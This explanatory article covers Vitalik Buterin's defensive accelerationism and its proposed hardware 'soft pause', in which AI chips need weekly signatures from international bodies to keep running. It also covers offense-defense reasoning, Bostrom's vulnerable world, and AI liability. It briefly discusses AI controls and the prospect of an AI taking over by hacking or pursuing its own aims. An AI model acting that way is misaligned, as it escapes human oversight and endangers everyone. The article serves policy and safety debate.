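# Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) and its proposal for a hardware-based soft pause on AI

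## Cypherpunks, accelerationists and the ideas behind the proposal

Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is a position on how societies should handle powerful new technologies. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, set it out in November 2023. He wants people to speed up protective technologies, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, and to prefer tools that spread power over tools that concentrate it. He distrusts safety plans that put a small group in charge, which is in tension with a conditional proposal he added in January 2025. Under that proposal, industrial AI chips would contain a component that lets international bodies switch off most of the world's AI computing power for a year or two.

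Buterin's support for an off switch on AI chips seems to conflict with the cypherpunk tradition he comes from. The cypherpunks, a movement of programmers that began around 1990, set out to build systems that no authority could switch off.

### What the cypherpunks wanted

The cypherpunks believed that cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret and proving who wrote them, could protect individuals where law and goodwill could not. Elon University lists Timothy May, Eric Hughes and John Gilmore as the movement's co-founders.

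In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, May (1992) predicted that computer networks would let two people do business and sign contracts without either learning the other's legal name. He wrote the text in mid-1988 and read it aloud at the cypherpunks' founding meeting in September 1992. A state that cannot trace a transaction has trouble taxing or regulating it, and May expected cryptography to weaken governments and corporations much as printing had weakened the medieval guilds. He expected governments to resist, citing national security, drug dealers, tax evaders and fears that society would fall apart. He granted that many of these concerns were valid, and that anonymous markets might even trade in assassinations, but he predicted that the technology would spread anyway.

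*A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, which Hughes dated 9 March 1993, is calmer and explains the distrust of central control better. It defines privacy as "the power to selectively reveal oneself to the world". Someone can buy a magazine with cash without giving a name, which the clerk doesn't need, but a payment system that records identities forces the buyer to reveal it every time. Hughes did not expect governments or companies to fix this out of kindness, because they gain from what they know about people. That incentive exists even if the people running them are decent. His remedy was to build systems in which the organization never learns the information.

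Hughes's best-known phrase is "Cypherpunks write code", and they gave the code away. He reasoned that "a widely dispersed system can't be shut down" and that laws against cryptography reach only as far as a nation's border. A month after the manifesto, the US government announced the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with a spare key for the authorities. The manifesto also has a less individualist strand. Hughes thought privacy had to be part of a social contract, since nobody can have an anonymous conversation alone, and he asked people to deploy these systems together for the common good.

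### Ethereum

Buterin was nineteen when he proposed Ethereum in late 2013. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so that no single operator can rewrite it. Bitcoin, the earliest successful one, uses the record for money. Ethereum also stores and runs small programs, called smart contracts, which can hold funds or count votes without a company as intermediary. According to the publisher's description of *Proof of Stake*, a collection of Buterin's essays, Ethereum was meant to replace government and corporate power over apps, organizations and society with power that users share, as Bitcoin had done for currency.

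Buterin still holds this view. On January 1, 2026, he called on Ethereum's developers to deliver the infrastructure for "a more free and open internet" (Fortune, 2026). In March he published a manifesto on "sanctuary technologies", and ten days later the Ethereum Foundation issued a 38-page mandate setting out similar ideas. Blockchain Commons quotes him on enabling "cooperation without coercion".

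Buterin himself draws the link to AI. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) described the philosophy as extending crypto's underlying values to other areas of technology. He listed those values as decentralization, resistance to censorship, and an open global economy and society. However, he does not share May's enthusiasm for the decline of the state, and this difference matters for his later proposal.

### Autumn 2023

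In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published his "techno-optimist manifesto", a call for faster technological progress through markets and capitalism. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a looser movement with a similar outlook, was gaining followers at the same time. Its supporters want technology, including AI, to advance as fast as possible so that the benefits arrive sooner.

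On November 17, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI had put a non-profit board in charge of the business so that concerns about dangerous AI could override the profit motive. The directors gave little explanation, employees threatened to quit en masse, and Altman was back within days. Many people saw the episode as a fight between accelerationists and effective altruists, members of a charitable movement that takes the risk of human extinction from AI seriously.

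Buterin published his reply on November 27. Roberts (2023), in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, read it as a response to Andreessen that endorsed much of the manifesto, and Buterin did agree with much of it. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) wrote that delaying technology in general by even a decade does enormous harm. He pointed to a century of rising life expectancy and sided with e/acc against regulators who had held up vaccines for Covid and malaria.

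Unlike the accelerationists, Buterin argued that the direction of technology matters because some technologies do far more good than others, and the pursuit of profit alone will not find the right ones. His example was the ozone layer, which is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol and kept to it. This was an unusual choice for someone with crypto roots, since the protocol is an international agreement that restricted an industry. He also argued that AI differs from other inventions because it is a new type of mind and might overtake humans. He cited a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5 to 10% on average. He called the danger a speculative hypothesis, but one that had survived more than a decade of scrutiny.

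Buterin responded to the safety camp with a concern about concentrated power. He saw the OpenAI board as "an abject failure", with five unaccountable people acting on secret information. More broadly, he saw too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" in the hope that they would use it wisely. AI makes that hope riskier. Large empires used to leave some freedom at the edges because rulers had limited attention and had to rely on people who might refuse an order. Both limits disappear if software watches the population and robots do the fighting. A commentator at the crypto news site Unchained went further than Buterin, arguing that the two camps were branches of one Silicon Valley ideology and that both led to authoritarianism.

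Informal polls in the essay anticipate the later proposal. Buterin had asked his followers on three platforms whether, if a technology were too dangerous to release freely, they would prefer a monopoly over it or a ten-year delay. He varied who the monopolist would be, and delay won overwhelmingly every time. Polls of his followers reveal little about the public, but they suggest that this group objects more to concentrated power than to waiting.

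He named his alternative d/acc. The "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. "Differential" refers to the idea that some technologies should advance faster than others.

### The technical pieces

The soft pause relies on a few tools, most of which the cypherpunks already knew and valued.

A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, and that anyone can check. In a toy version of RSA, a scheme from the 1970s, the signer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. To sign the message "2", the signer raises 2 to the 7th power, which gives 128, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 29. Anyone can check that 29 is the signature for "2", and for no other message, by raising 29 to the 3rd power, which gives 24,389, and dividing by 33 to get the remainder 2. Signatures are easy to forge with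 numbers this small, because 33 is 3 times 11 and the secret 7 can be worked out from those two factors. Real RSA keys commonly use numbers of more than 600 digits, and their security depends on how hard those numbers are to factor.

That kind of assumption can become outdated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reported on December 3 that the US government and eight companies, including Google and Microsoft, were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. A chip that has to check signatures for years would need a signature scheme that stays secure for as long as the chip is in use.

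A small firm might let its bank pay a bill only if two of its three directors sign. The firm can then still pay its suppliers if one director falls ill or loses a key, and a dishonest director cannot empty the account alone. Requiring all three signatures makes theft harder still, but it also lets any director block every payment by doing nothing. Buterin chose this stricter 3-of-3 rule.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a person who cannot see color might doubt that a red ball and a green ball, otherwise identical, are different. To test a friend who says they are, the person hides the balls, either swaps them or leaves them in place, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A friend who can see the difference will always answer correctly, while one who is bluffing has a 50% chance each time and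 about a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly twenty times in a row. The person ends up convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red. Buterin gives the example of software that can prove a person holds a validly signed passport from a given country without revealing which citizen it is.

Trusted hardware is a component that protects its secrets and enforces its rules even if someone tampers with the rest of the device. The chip on a bank card, for example, can approve a payment with a key that it never reveals. Buterin has praised similar chips in phones, which stay secure even if the rest of the phone is hacked, and May had listed "tamper-proof boxes" among the tools of crypto anarchy. In these cases the component mostly serves the person carrying it. The same technique can also restrict the owner, as when a games console blocks a copied game, and a lock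 on an AI chip would do the same.

Such a lock can be applied to AI because AI needs so much specialized hardware. A modern AI model is mostly a set of large tables of numbers, and training or running it consists mostly of multiplying tables together. Multiplying two tables with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each takes a billion multiplications and produces a million results. None of these results depends on another, so they can be calculated at the same time. An ordinary processor has at most a few dozen cores to share the work, while AI chips, which grew out of graphics cards, have thousands of small calculating units.

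By a common rule of thumb, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model is about six times its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of fragments of training text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments therefore needs roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take about 500 years, while 16,000 of them would finish in under two weeks. Buterin observed in 2025 that the quality of AI had depended heavily on this kind of computing power, known as compute, across several generations, especially early in a new approach. Hughes was right that nobody can destroy software once enough people have copies, but a data center full of chips is expensive, bulky and easy to count.

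### The soft pause, and Buterin's texts from 2023 to 2026

Buterin's essay of November 27, 2023, contained no specific plan for slowing AI down. Critics from the AI safety community replied that good defenses might take half a century to build, while AI more capable than any human could be about six years away, so someone would also have to slow the dangerous work. Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his essay and answered it on January 5, 2025.

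Buterin's preferred tool was liability, the rule that people who cause harm can be sued for it. He would go for a soft pause only if he "was convinced that we need something more 'muscular'". A soft pause means being able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment, to give humanity time to prepare. Makers of industrial-scale AI hardware, but not of consumer devices, would build in a trusted chip that lets the machine keep running only if it receives signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military affiliation. The signatures would not be specific to any device, so the signers could permit all the locked chips or none of them. Buterin presented both liability and the pause as imperfect stopgaps.

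In later texts, including "Balance of power" (December 30, 2025), he returned to the question of who should hold power. According to the crypto news site ForkLog, he asked every serious project to plan how to keep power from concentrating inside it, just as it plans its funding, and again recommended d/acc.

By November 2026 the argument had moved to the AI companies. Francis (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, reported on November 9 that Buterin backed slowing the race to build AI data centers. On November 28, in *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) disagreed with the blogger Scott Alexander, one of his heroes since his teens. Alexander wanted to keep room for a "Plan C", in which safety-minded companies race ahead of the rest, pause together just before AI becomes dangerous, work on making it safe, and release it at the last moment before their rivals catch up. Buterin replied that this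 amounts to the same thing as cruder calls for national dominance, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys accelerate to get there first. He claimed only medium confidence in his view. He judged a course of action by whether it would still make the world better if everyone followed it, and argued that Plan C fails this test because every laboratory can cast itself as the responsible one.

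According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin favors spreading defensive AI tools widely, and suggested a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split a model's parameters between jurisdictions, making it hard for one organization to control the full set. *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), also from EconoTimes, lists cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight among his remedies.

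## How d/acc decides which technologies to speed up

To apply d/acc, people have to judge whether a technology makes it easier to attack others or to protect them. Buterin uses "attack" to mean anything done against other people's interests that they feel they have to respond to, so it covers scams and engineered viruses as well as invasions. The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack people compared with how hard it is to protect them.

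### Why easy defense should favor freedom

One reason to prefer defense is that fewer people get hurt. Buterin also makes a political argument. If attacking is easy, every group has reason to fear its neighbors and strike first. He expects this to lead to a period of war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. Small communities can look after themselves without a powerful protector if defense is easy, which gives decentralized or democratic government a better chance of lasting. New technology shifts the balance between attack and defense, so people who choose what to build also influence which kinds of government survive.

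Buterin also favors defensive technology because of a failed experiment. He advised Gitcoin Grants, a program that divides money among projects partly by how many people donate to them. After a row over payments to Twitter influencers, he proposed letting participants also pay to reduce a project's funding, and "lots of people hated it". He concluded that groups without a central authority are much worse at punishing than at rewarding, and tend to end up with either mob justice or a board that decides for everyone. Defensive technology reduces the need to punish. If vaccines arrive quickly, nobody has to go after the people who spread a disease, and if software is secure, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers.

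Buterin's main historical example is Switzerland, which leaves much of its power to the cantons and settles major questions by referendum. He credits its survival to both skillful politics and the Alps. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he said the mountains protected the country for about four years while the Nazis surrounded it. He also cites Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where the political scientist James C. Scott described peoples who lived for centuries beyond the reach of lowland states. His opposite example is the Eurasian steppe, open ground where peoples either conquered their neighbors or were conquered by them.

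These cases are not enough to support Buterin's argument, because he chose ones that fit it and others don't. Tokugawa Japan was an island country that was hard to invade, but it was a military dictatorship for two and a half centuries. The Incas ran a centralized empire from the Andes. Britain, which Buterin counts among the freer sea powers, was safe enough behind the Channel to conquer much of the world. The best counterexample is one he mentions himself, the medieval castle. It was an excellent defensive technology, but it helped to produce feudalism because only a lord could afford one.

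Easy defense does still help an existing free society last, as long as ordinary people hold the means of defense. This weaker claim is enough for d/acc, since Buterin wants technologies to be decentralized as well as defensive. Zomia also gives him a reason for urgency. Scott thought that the hills largely lost their independence after 1945, once states had all-weather roads, aircraft and telephones. If terrain no longer protects people, they will have to build defenses instead.

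### Four kinds of defense

Buterin divides defense into four domains. Two are physical, one large-scale and the other microscopic. The two digital domains are cyber defense, where reasonable people would agree on who the attacker is, and information defense, where they might not.

Large-scale physical defense includes missile shields, but Buterin is wary of military technology because an engineer who works on it to help Ukraine can't control who uses it in the next war. He would rather make essential supplies more resilient, since he expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains rather than from blast and radiation. A village with its own solar panels and batteries, for example, can keep its water pumps and refrigerators running after the grid fails, and the panels don't threaten the next village. He also praises Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept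 Ukraine connected, although it only partly meets his standard because it needs little local infrastructure but can be switched off by one company. Solar panels come closer because villages can use them independently, though they can't manufacture them.

Buterin's most developed example of biological defense is clean indoor air. A disease's reproduction number is the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak grows while each patient infects more than one other person on average, and shrinks when each infects fewer. The worst case Buterin described to 80,000 Hours is an engineered plague with a reproduction number of 18, about as contagious as measles, that kills 45% of those infected. Filters or ultraviolet lamps might cut the time virus particles stay in a room's air from an hour to a minute, and he guessed that this could halve the reproduction number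 to nine or less. That would slow the plague without stopping it, so he also wants early warning from wastewater, and vaccines that go from genetic sequence to production within days. Ideally these would be nasal sprays, which people could take without a nurse.

Zero-knowledge proofs are an example of cyber defense. People who hide their location with a VPN, or who browse from countries that websites flag as suspicious, repeatedly have to click on pictures of fire hydrants to prove they are human. These checks are mainly meant to stop one attacker from posing as a million visitors. With a zero-knowledge proof, a visitor's device could instead use a secret tied to a passport to compute an ID number for each website, along with a proof that the number comes from a valid passport. The number would be the same on every visit to that website, so one person couldn't pose as two, and it wouldn't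 reveal who they were.

Information defense deals with scams and misinformation. Buterin's favorite example is Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users write corrections to other people's posts and vote on which corrections should appear. In a plain majority vote the larger political camp would win. X's algorithm instead gives every note a helpfulness score and a polarity, meaning its political leaning, and gives every user a friendliness score and a polarity. It then looks for the values that best predict all the votes:

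vote ≈ note's helpfulness + user's friendliness + (note's polarity × user's polarity)

Suppose 900 left-leaning users, with a polarity of −1, all approve a note, and 100 right-leaning users, with a polarity of +1, all reject it. If an approval counts as 1, a rejection counts as 0, and friendliness is zero, then giving the note a helpfulness of 0.5 and a polarity of −0.5 predicts every vote: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 on the left and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on the right. If 80% of each camp approves a second note, that note gets a helpfulness of 0.8 and a polarity of zero. The first note has more approval overall, 90% to 80%, but the algorithm ranks the second higher because both camps like it.

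Buterin acknowledged weaknesses in the system. During the war in Gaza, some notes appeared a day late, after people had already made up their minds, and there were complaints that Russia was using large numbers of accounts to vote down notes about Ukraine. To reduce the delay, he suggested giving more weight to users whose early votes match the consensus two days later.

In 2025 Buterin added an axis from "survive" to "thrive". His earlier essay had recommended some technologies that are not really defensive, such as brain-computer interfaces, and he felt that these had little connection to the rest. He now argues that the same science often helps people both survive and thrive. Research on how the coronavirus lingers in the body may explain long Covid and may also help with Alzheimer's disease and aging. Solar power keeps a town running in a disaster and supports clean growth the rest of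 the time. The overlap is plausible in his examples, but the new axis makes the rule easier to satisfy, because almost any inventor can claim the d/acc label if helping people flourish is enough to qualify.

### A pandemic in 2042

Buterin uses a short story to explain how the four domains would work together. In 2042, news arrives of a possible pandemic. Wastewater monitoring and public analysis of social media caught the previous two early enough to stop them completely. This time, prediction markets, where people bet on future events, put the chance of at least 10,000 cases at 60%. Scientists sequenced the virus yesterday, and owners of pocket air testers can already download an update that lets the devices detect it from a single breath or after 15 minutes in a room. Open instructions for making a vaccine in any modern medical facility are due within weeks.

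Most people do nothing and rely on the air filters around them. The main character has an immune condition, so an AI assistant running on their own device suggests only the venues with the safest air. It uses data from many thousands of people, and zero-knowledge proofs and related techniques protect their privacy. Two months later the disease has disappeared, although in the world of 2022 it might have been five times worse than Covid.

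The precautions in the story are voluntary. About 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they test positive, and together with the filters this pushes the reproduction number below one. Even if those 60% never infect anyone, the other 40% carry on as before, so the precautions can cut the reproduction number to 40% of its previous value at best. To end up below one, it must already be below 2.5 before anyone puts on a mask. In Buterin's worst-case plague, filters would cut the reproduction number from 18 to nine and voluntary precautions would cut it to 3.6, so the outbreak would keep growing until a vaccine arrived. The voluntary approach therefore depends on how much air people have cleaned before the outbreak, when few of them are worried.

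### Removing one element at a time

d/acc combines decentralization, defense and acceleration. Buterin argues for the combination by asking what happens if people give up one of the three.

Some people want to accelerate decentralized technology without caring whether it helps defenders. A few call themselves d/acc while describing their focus as "OFFENSE". Their approach might prevent a dictatorship by whichever group they fear, but if attack remains easy, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or that someone will offer protection and then stay in power permanently. Buterin also doubts that power would stay spread out without effort. More than 70% of the Ethereum network once relied on a single program, Prysm, and Buterin credits deliberate effort by the community, rather than the market, for bringing this below 45%. Power could be harder to balance among AIs. If every AI doubles its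 capability each year, one that starts 10% ahead stays 10% ahead, but if more capable AIs also improve faster, the lead grows.

Others want defense and progress but are happy for a central authority to run them. Buterin objects that the danger often comes from the central authority itself. Governments funded research that made viruses more dangerous, and he thinks this may have caused the Covid pandemic. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air, and compulsory measures led to a political backlash. The origin of Covid is still disputed, so the WHO's delay is the stronger evidence. He also counts secrecy as a mild form of central control, for example when vaccine makers resist public scrutiny. The "sanctuary technologies" of his 2026 manifesto are meant to avoid central control. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and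 Pande, 2026) describes them as systems that offer safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom.

A third group would keep defense decentralized and slow technology or economic growth. Buterin thinks this gives up enormous benefits and is unstable, because whoever advances anyway will get ahead. He grants that restraint sometimes works, as with nuclear non-proliferation so far, but thinks it can't work forever, which leaves room for a temporary pause.

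This argument by elimination gives reasons to want all three elements, but it does not show that all three are available for every threat, since some threats may have no decentralized defense.

### Bostrom and the vulnerable world

The idea of choosing which technologies come first is older than d/acc. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous technologies, especially any that could wipe out humanity, and speeding up those that reduce such dangers. He called this principle differential technological development. Buterin wrote that, for effective altruists, d/acc is a "re-branding" of this idea with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

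The principle is useful even if nobody can prevent an invention forever, because the order in which inventions arrive still matters. A vaccine is far more useful before a plague than after it. In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom concluded that scientists should not work on separating uranium isotopes with lasers, which could make bomb material easier to produce. He also concluded that they should think twice before speeding up DNA synthesis machines and should work on better monitoring of disease outbreaks.

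The same paper explains where the principle stops helping. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and Bostrom attributes this to luck. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the penalty. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people, and winning over half of them would still leave more than 4,000.

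Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless civilization leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual from committing a terrible crime, no mechanism reliably makes states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few wishing to destroy. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

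If the world is vulnerable in this way and no protective technology exists, Bostrom sees extremely effective policing and strong global governance as the only two general remedies. He illustrates the policing with a "freedom tag", a device worn by everyone that constantly uploads encrypted video and audio for machines to interpret. According to *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, an article about the paper, giving everyone in the world a $140 tag would cost less than 1% of global output.

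Buterin cites Bostrom's freedom tag as an extreme example of safety through central control. Bostrom did not recommend it outright. He considers his vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A reader defending him in a discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quoted his view that the case for surveillance is only about as strong as the hypothesis is likely to be true.

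The disagreement is partly factual, because d/acc can work if every serious threat has a defense that small groups can operate, and nobody knows whether that is true. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Michael Nielsen (2023) called inventions that are trivial to make and could end civilization "recipes for ruin". He finds d/acc very sensible if none exist, but if some do, he thinks it is a good start that leaves out the main problem of how to avoid discovering them. Buterin has no protective technology to offer against a hypothetical bomb made of glass and a battery, but he told 80,000 Hours that he was open to also slowing specific sectors if the need became clear over the following decade.

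### Dual use and weak incentives

Sorting technologies into offensive and defensive is difficult. Nielsen considered calling a technology offensive if one group can use it to kill another, and defensive if it can save lives. But a group can kill its neighbors by withholding a vaccine, which nobody would call a weapon. And countries with nuclear weapons often describe them as defensive. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes a more pessimistic view from the mathematician John von Neumann, who predicted in 1955 that any attempt to separate useful from harmful subjects "would probably diffuse into nothing in a decade".

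Buterin replies that "freedom" and "equality" have unclear boundaries too, and people still find them useful. He classes nuclear weapons as favoring attack and nuclear power as roughly neutral. His answer works well for clear cases such as air filters but helps less with general-purpose tools, of which AI is the most important. An AI that finds flaws in software is equally useful to people who want to fix them and people who want to exploit them. Which side benefits more then depends on who gets it first and how quickly they can act on the results.

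No one has to follow the rule, either. Safety is a public good, meaning people benefit from it whether or not they pay, so markets tend to supply too little of it. Nielsen points out that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times the profit. Buterin complained to 80,000 Hours that many basic defenses against pandemics would cost governments perhaps $5 billion at most and still weren't happening. A windfall funded much of the work he supports. In 2021 he received a large gift of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, and gave much of it to a Covid relief group in India. He expected the group to get at most about $25 million for the coins, but it got $470 million, some of which went to research on airborne disease.

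Buterin hopes that ideas can influence engineers directly, because many of them want more than profit. There is some evidence for this, since the startup incubator Entrepreneur First launched a program for defensive technology after reading his essay. But he has also said that when he recommends something to Ethereum developers, perhaps 10% of the response is changed behavior and 90% is a new description of what they were already doing.

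In 2025 Buterin suggested better ways to fund public goods. In one, called "deep funding", human jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Competing AI models extend these judgments to a very large number of projects, and the models that agree best with the jurors determine how the money is divided. This could make a fund fairer and harder to capture, but someone still has to put money into it.

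### Whether AI favors the attacker

Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for early work on digital money, raised a more basic problem. As the interviewer Rob Wiblin summarized it for 80,000 Hours, advanced AI would speed up research in every direction at once, and an advantage for attackers in just one direction might be enough to destroy civilization. The risk grows with the number of directions. If there are ten, and each has an independent 95% chance of being safe, the chance that all ten are safe is only about 60%.

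Buterin answered that strength in one area can compensate for weakness in another. Military history offers examples, but this works only where one defense can substitute for another. Secure software does not stop a virus from spreading between people. He was more convincing when he argued that each defense blocks some of the ways a disaster could happen. If computers are secure, an AI is much less likely to take over by hacking. He added that technology might eventually settle at a level where defense is manageable, but that sudden jumps along the way tempt governments to attack before their rivals catch up.

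Wiblin suggested that the outcome may depend on what is under attack. People can repair a flaw in a program almost as soon as they find it, but they cannot rewrite the human body in the same way. Buterin proposes placing protective machines between people and the threat. Some cryptocurrency wallets already simulate a payment before the user approves it and warn about anything suspicious, and air filters similarly protect the lungs. This approach is reasonable, but critics with short AI timelines doubt that there will be time to install such protections.

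### Whether secure software is within reach

Buterin was most hopeful about software. He asked 80,000 Hours listeners to imagine that everyone, good or bad, had a free and perfect tool for finding bugs. Developers would run it automatically before every release, so attackers with the same tool would find nothing to exploit. He thought code could plausibly end up without bugs. That seemed far away in 2024, but he noted that AI can go from no ability to superhuman ability within five years.

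He also hoped that AI would help people write code with mathematically proven properties. A computer can check such a proof, which covers every input within its scope rather than only the ones someone tests. But the proof guarantees only the property it establishes, so a program proven never to crash could still send a user's password to the wrong person.

Buterin's reasoning is strongest for new code, which developers can check before anyone else sees it. Old code is already running on other people's machines, and attackers can exploit any flaw AI finds there until someone writes a fix and users install it. By its own standard, d/acc should therefore speed up software repair at least as much as the search for flaws, including by paying the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source code.

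## Other ways to slow AI: liability, export controls, moratoriums and lab-led pauses

Critics who expect powerful AI within a few years mostly accept that clean air, secure software and fast vaccines are worth having, but object that there isn't enough time to put them in place. As Buterin summarized their case in January 2025, human-level AI looked about three years away, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, about three years beyond that. The critics expected slowing AI down to require regulations strict enough to upset powerful people.

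The criticism applies more to some defenses than others. A software company can send a fix to most of its users within weeks, but cleaning the air in the world's schools and offices means refitting them building by building. AI may shorten part of the wait for new defenses, because engineers and biologists already use it, and Buterin counts this among his reasons for hope. It does much less to speed up construction or public budgeting.

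The timeline is uncertain. In 2025 Buterin thought superintelligence might take five years or fifty. By November 2026, AI had gone from chatbots to proving the Riemann hypothesis in two years, and Buterin described two schools of thought. One expects a change as large as the industrial revolution, with people still doing much of the work for now. The other thinks AI able to destroy the world may be less than three years away. The blogger Nicholas Decker, in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. Buterin left the question open and asked which rules he would support in the least convenient case, where the risk is high and only about five years remain.

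### Rules based on training cost

In 2024, California's legislature tried to regulate only the most dangerous AI models by singling out the most expensive ones. Its bill, SB-1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and versions adapted with more than $10 million of further training (fine-tuning). It would have required developers to take safety-testing measures before release and made them liable for harm if they took too little care. Many opponents called the bill a threat to open-source AI, models that anyone can download and modify. Buterin disagreed, because the thresholds were so high that even Meta's Llama 3, one of the best free models at the time, probably fell below them. California's governor vetoed the bill that September.

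A few months later, Buterin saw a larger problem with SB-1047. He thought it was "overfitted", a term from statistics for a model that matches its original data so closely that it fails on new data. The bill's $100 million threshold suited the leading models of 2024, but the Chinese company DeepSeek then trained V3, a model of similar quality, for about $6 million. That figure leaves out salaries and earlier experiments, but it is comparable to the threshold because the bill would also have counted only the computing cost of training. Newer models such as OpenAI's o1 also do more of their computing when they answer a question. A company that spent $20 million on training a model and $500 million on running it would not have been covered.

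Lawmakers can update thresholds. SB-1047 would have let a state agency revise its computation threshold from 2027, but not its $100 million cost minimum. California's later law, SB 53, has no cost threshold. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a company with that revenue is exempt from those duties if it trains with less computation.

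A threshold can also be useful without covering every model. Frontier companies spend far more than those that follow, so the first dangerous model would probably come from a big spender the rule covers. This buys time until a cheaper copy appears. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander estimated that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best "open-weight" ones, whose parameters anyone can download. Six months would help in an emergency, but it isn't long enough to refit many buildings.

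Buterin was also concerned about the military. He thinks armed forces are the most likely to be responsible if superintelligence leads to catastrophe, because they are willing to do frightening things and easily make mistakes. He cites the past half-century of biosecurity as evidence. In 1979, for example, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, four years after a treaty banning biological weapons came into force. Buterin expects any government that passes a safety law to exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it. The European Union did much of this in its AI Act, which excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defense or national security purposes.

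Such an exemption matters less while armed forces use nearly the same models as everyone else, because developers must make the public version comply anyway. It matters a lot if a government starts its own program or a company trains a separate model for military use.

Buterin still saw some hope for regulation. He looked for rules that would make sense even after the technology changed and would leave as little room as possible for exemptions.

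### Making someone pay for the damage

Liability was Buterin's first choice because it does not require lawmakers to predict how AI will work. A court can decide who caused the damage and whether they should pay for it, whatever the size of the model. Libertarian-leaning economists often support liability for the same reason. Deciding whom to hold responsible is harder, and Buterin considered four groups.

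Buterin thinks liability for users creates the best incentives, because the user decides whether a model is used to help a student or attack a bank. He also expects liable users to prefer AI that regularly checks what they want. He hopes for AI of this kind, which he compares to "mecha suits for the human mind", and fears self-sustaining systems that pursue their own aims. He sees another advantage in placing liability close to the point of use, because developers who fear lawsuits over other people's actions may keep their models secret, demand identity documents or shut out whole countries.

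However, a user may be anonymous or have no money. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI company is identifiable and can pay, and that such customers would insist on products that keep their legal risk low. He accepts that this only partly answers the objection, and that someone who can pay must also have a reason to take care.

Deployers, the companies that offer AI as a service, and developers, who build it, usually do have money, and they have a lot of influence over how safe a model is. Critics say liability for them would not work with open models, because people can run a downloaded model without a deployer, and its developer can't control what they do with it. Buterin thinks this is manageable, since the most powerful models will probably be closed. If they turn out to be open, liability for deployers would achieve little but also do little harm.

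He defends this with a broader principle that he calls a "tax" on control. People may build things they don't control, but if they keep control, they must use some of it, say 20%, for public purposes. A company that can monitor and switch off its model would therefore have more obligations than a programmer who published one and kept no control over it. This is reasonable for most software, but a company with a dangerous AI model could reduce its obligations by publishing the model, which nobody could then recall.

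The fourth and least familiar group is people who own or operate equipment that an AI takes over, for example by hacking it, and uses to cause a catastrophe. Buterin suggests holding them liable, which would give the owner of a poorly protected server or DNA synthesis machine a financial reason to secure it. This fits d/acc better than any other form of liability, because it encourages defense throughout the economy without a central plan. It would also push owners to fix old software that AI can now search for flaws. Many put off such repairs because they cost money and mainly protect other people.

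This form of liability makes the victim of a crime pay. Courts could limit the unfairness by holding owners liable only if they failed to take reasonable care. A hospital that installed updates promptly would then owe nothing, while one that ignored them for years would pay. Even so, large companies can afford lawyers and insurance more easily than small ones. Buterin warns against imposing liability everywhere, because fear of lawsuits can keep newcomers from inventing.

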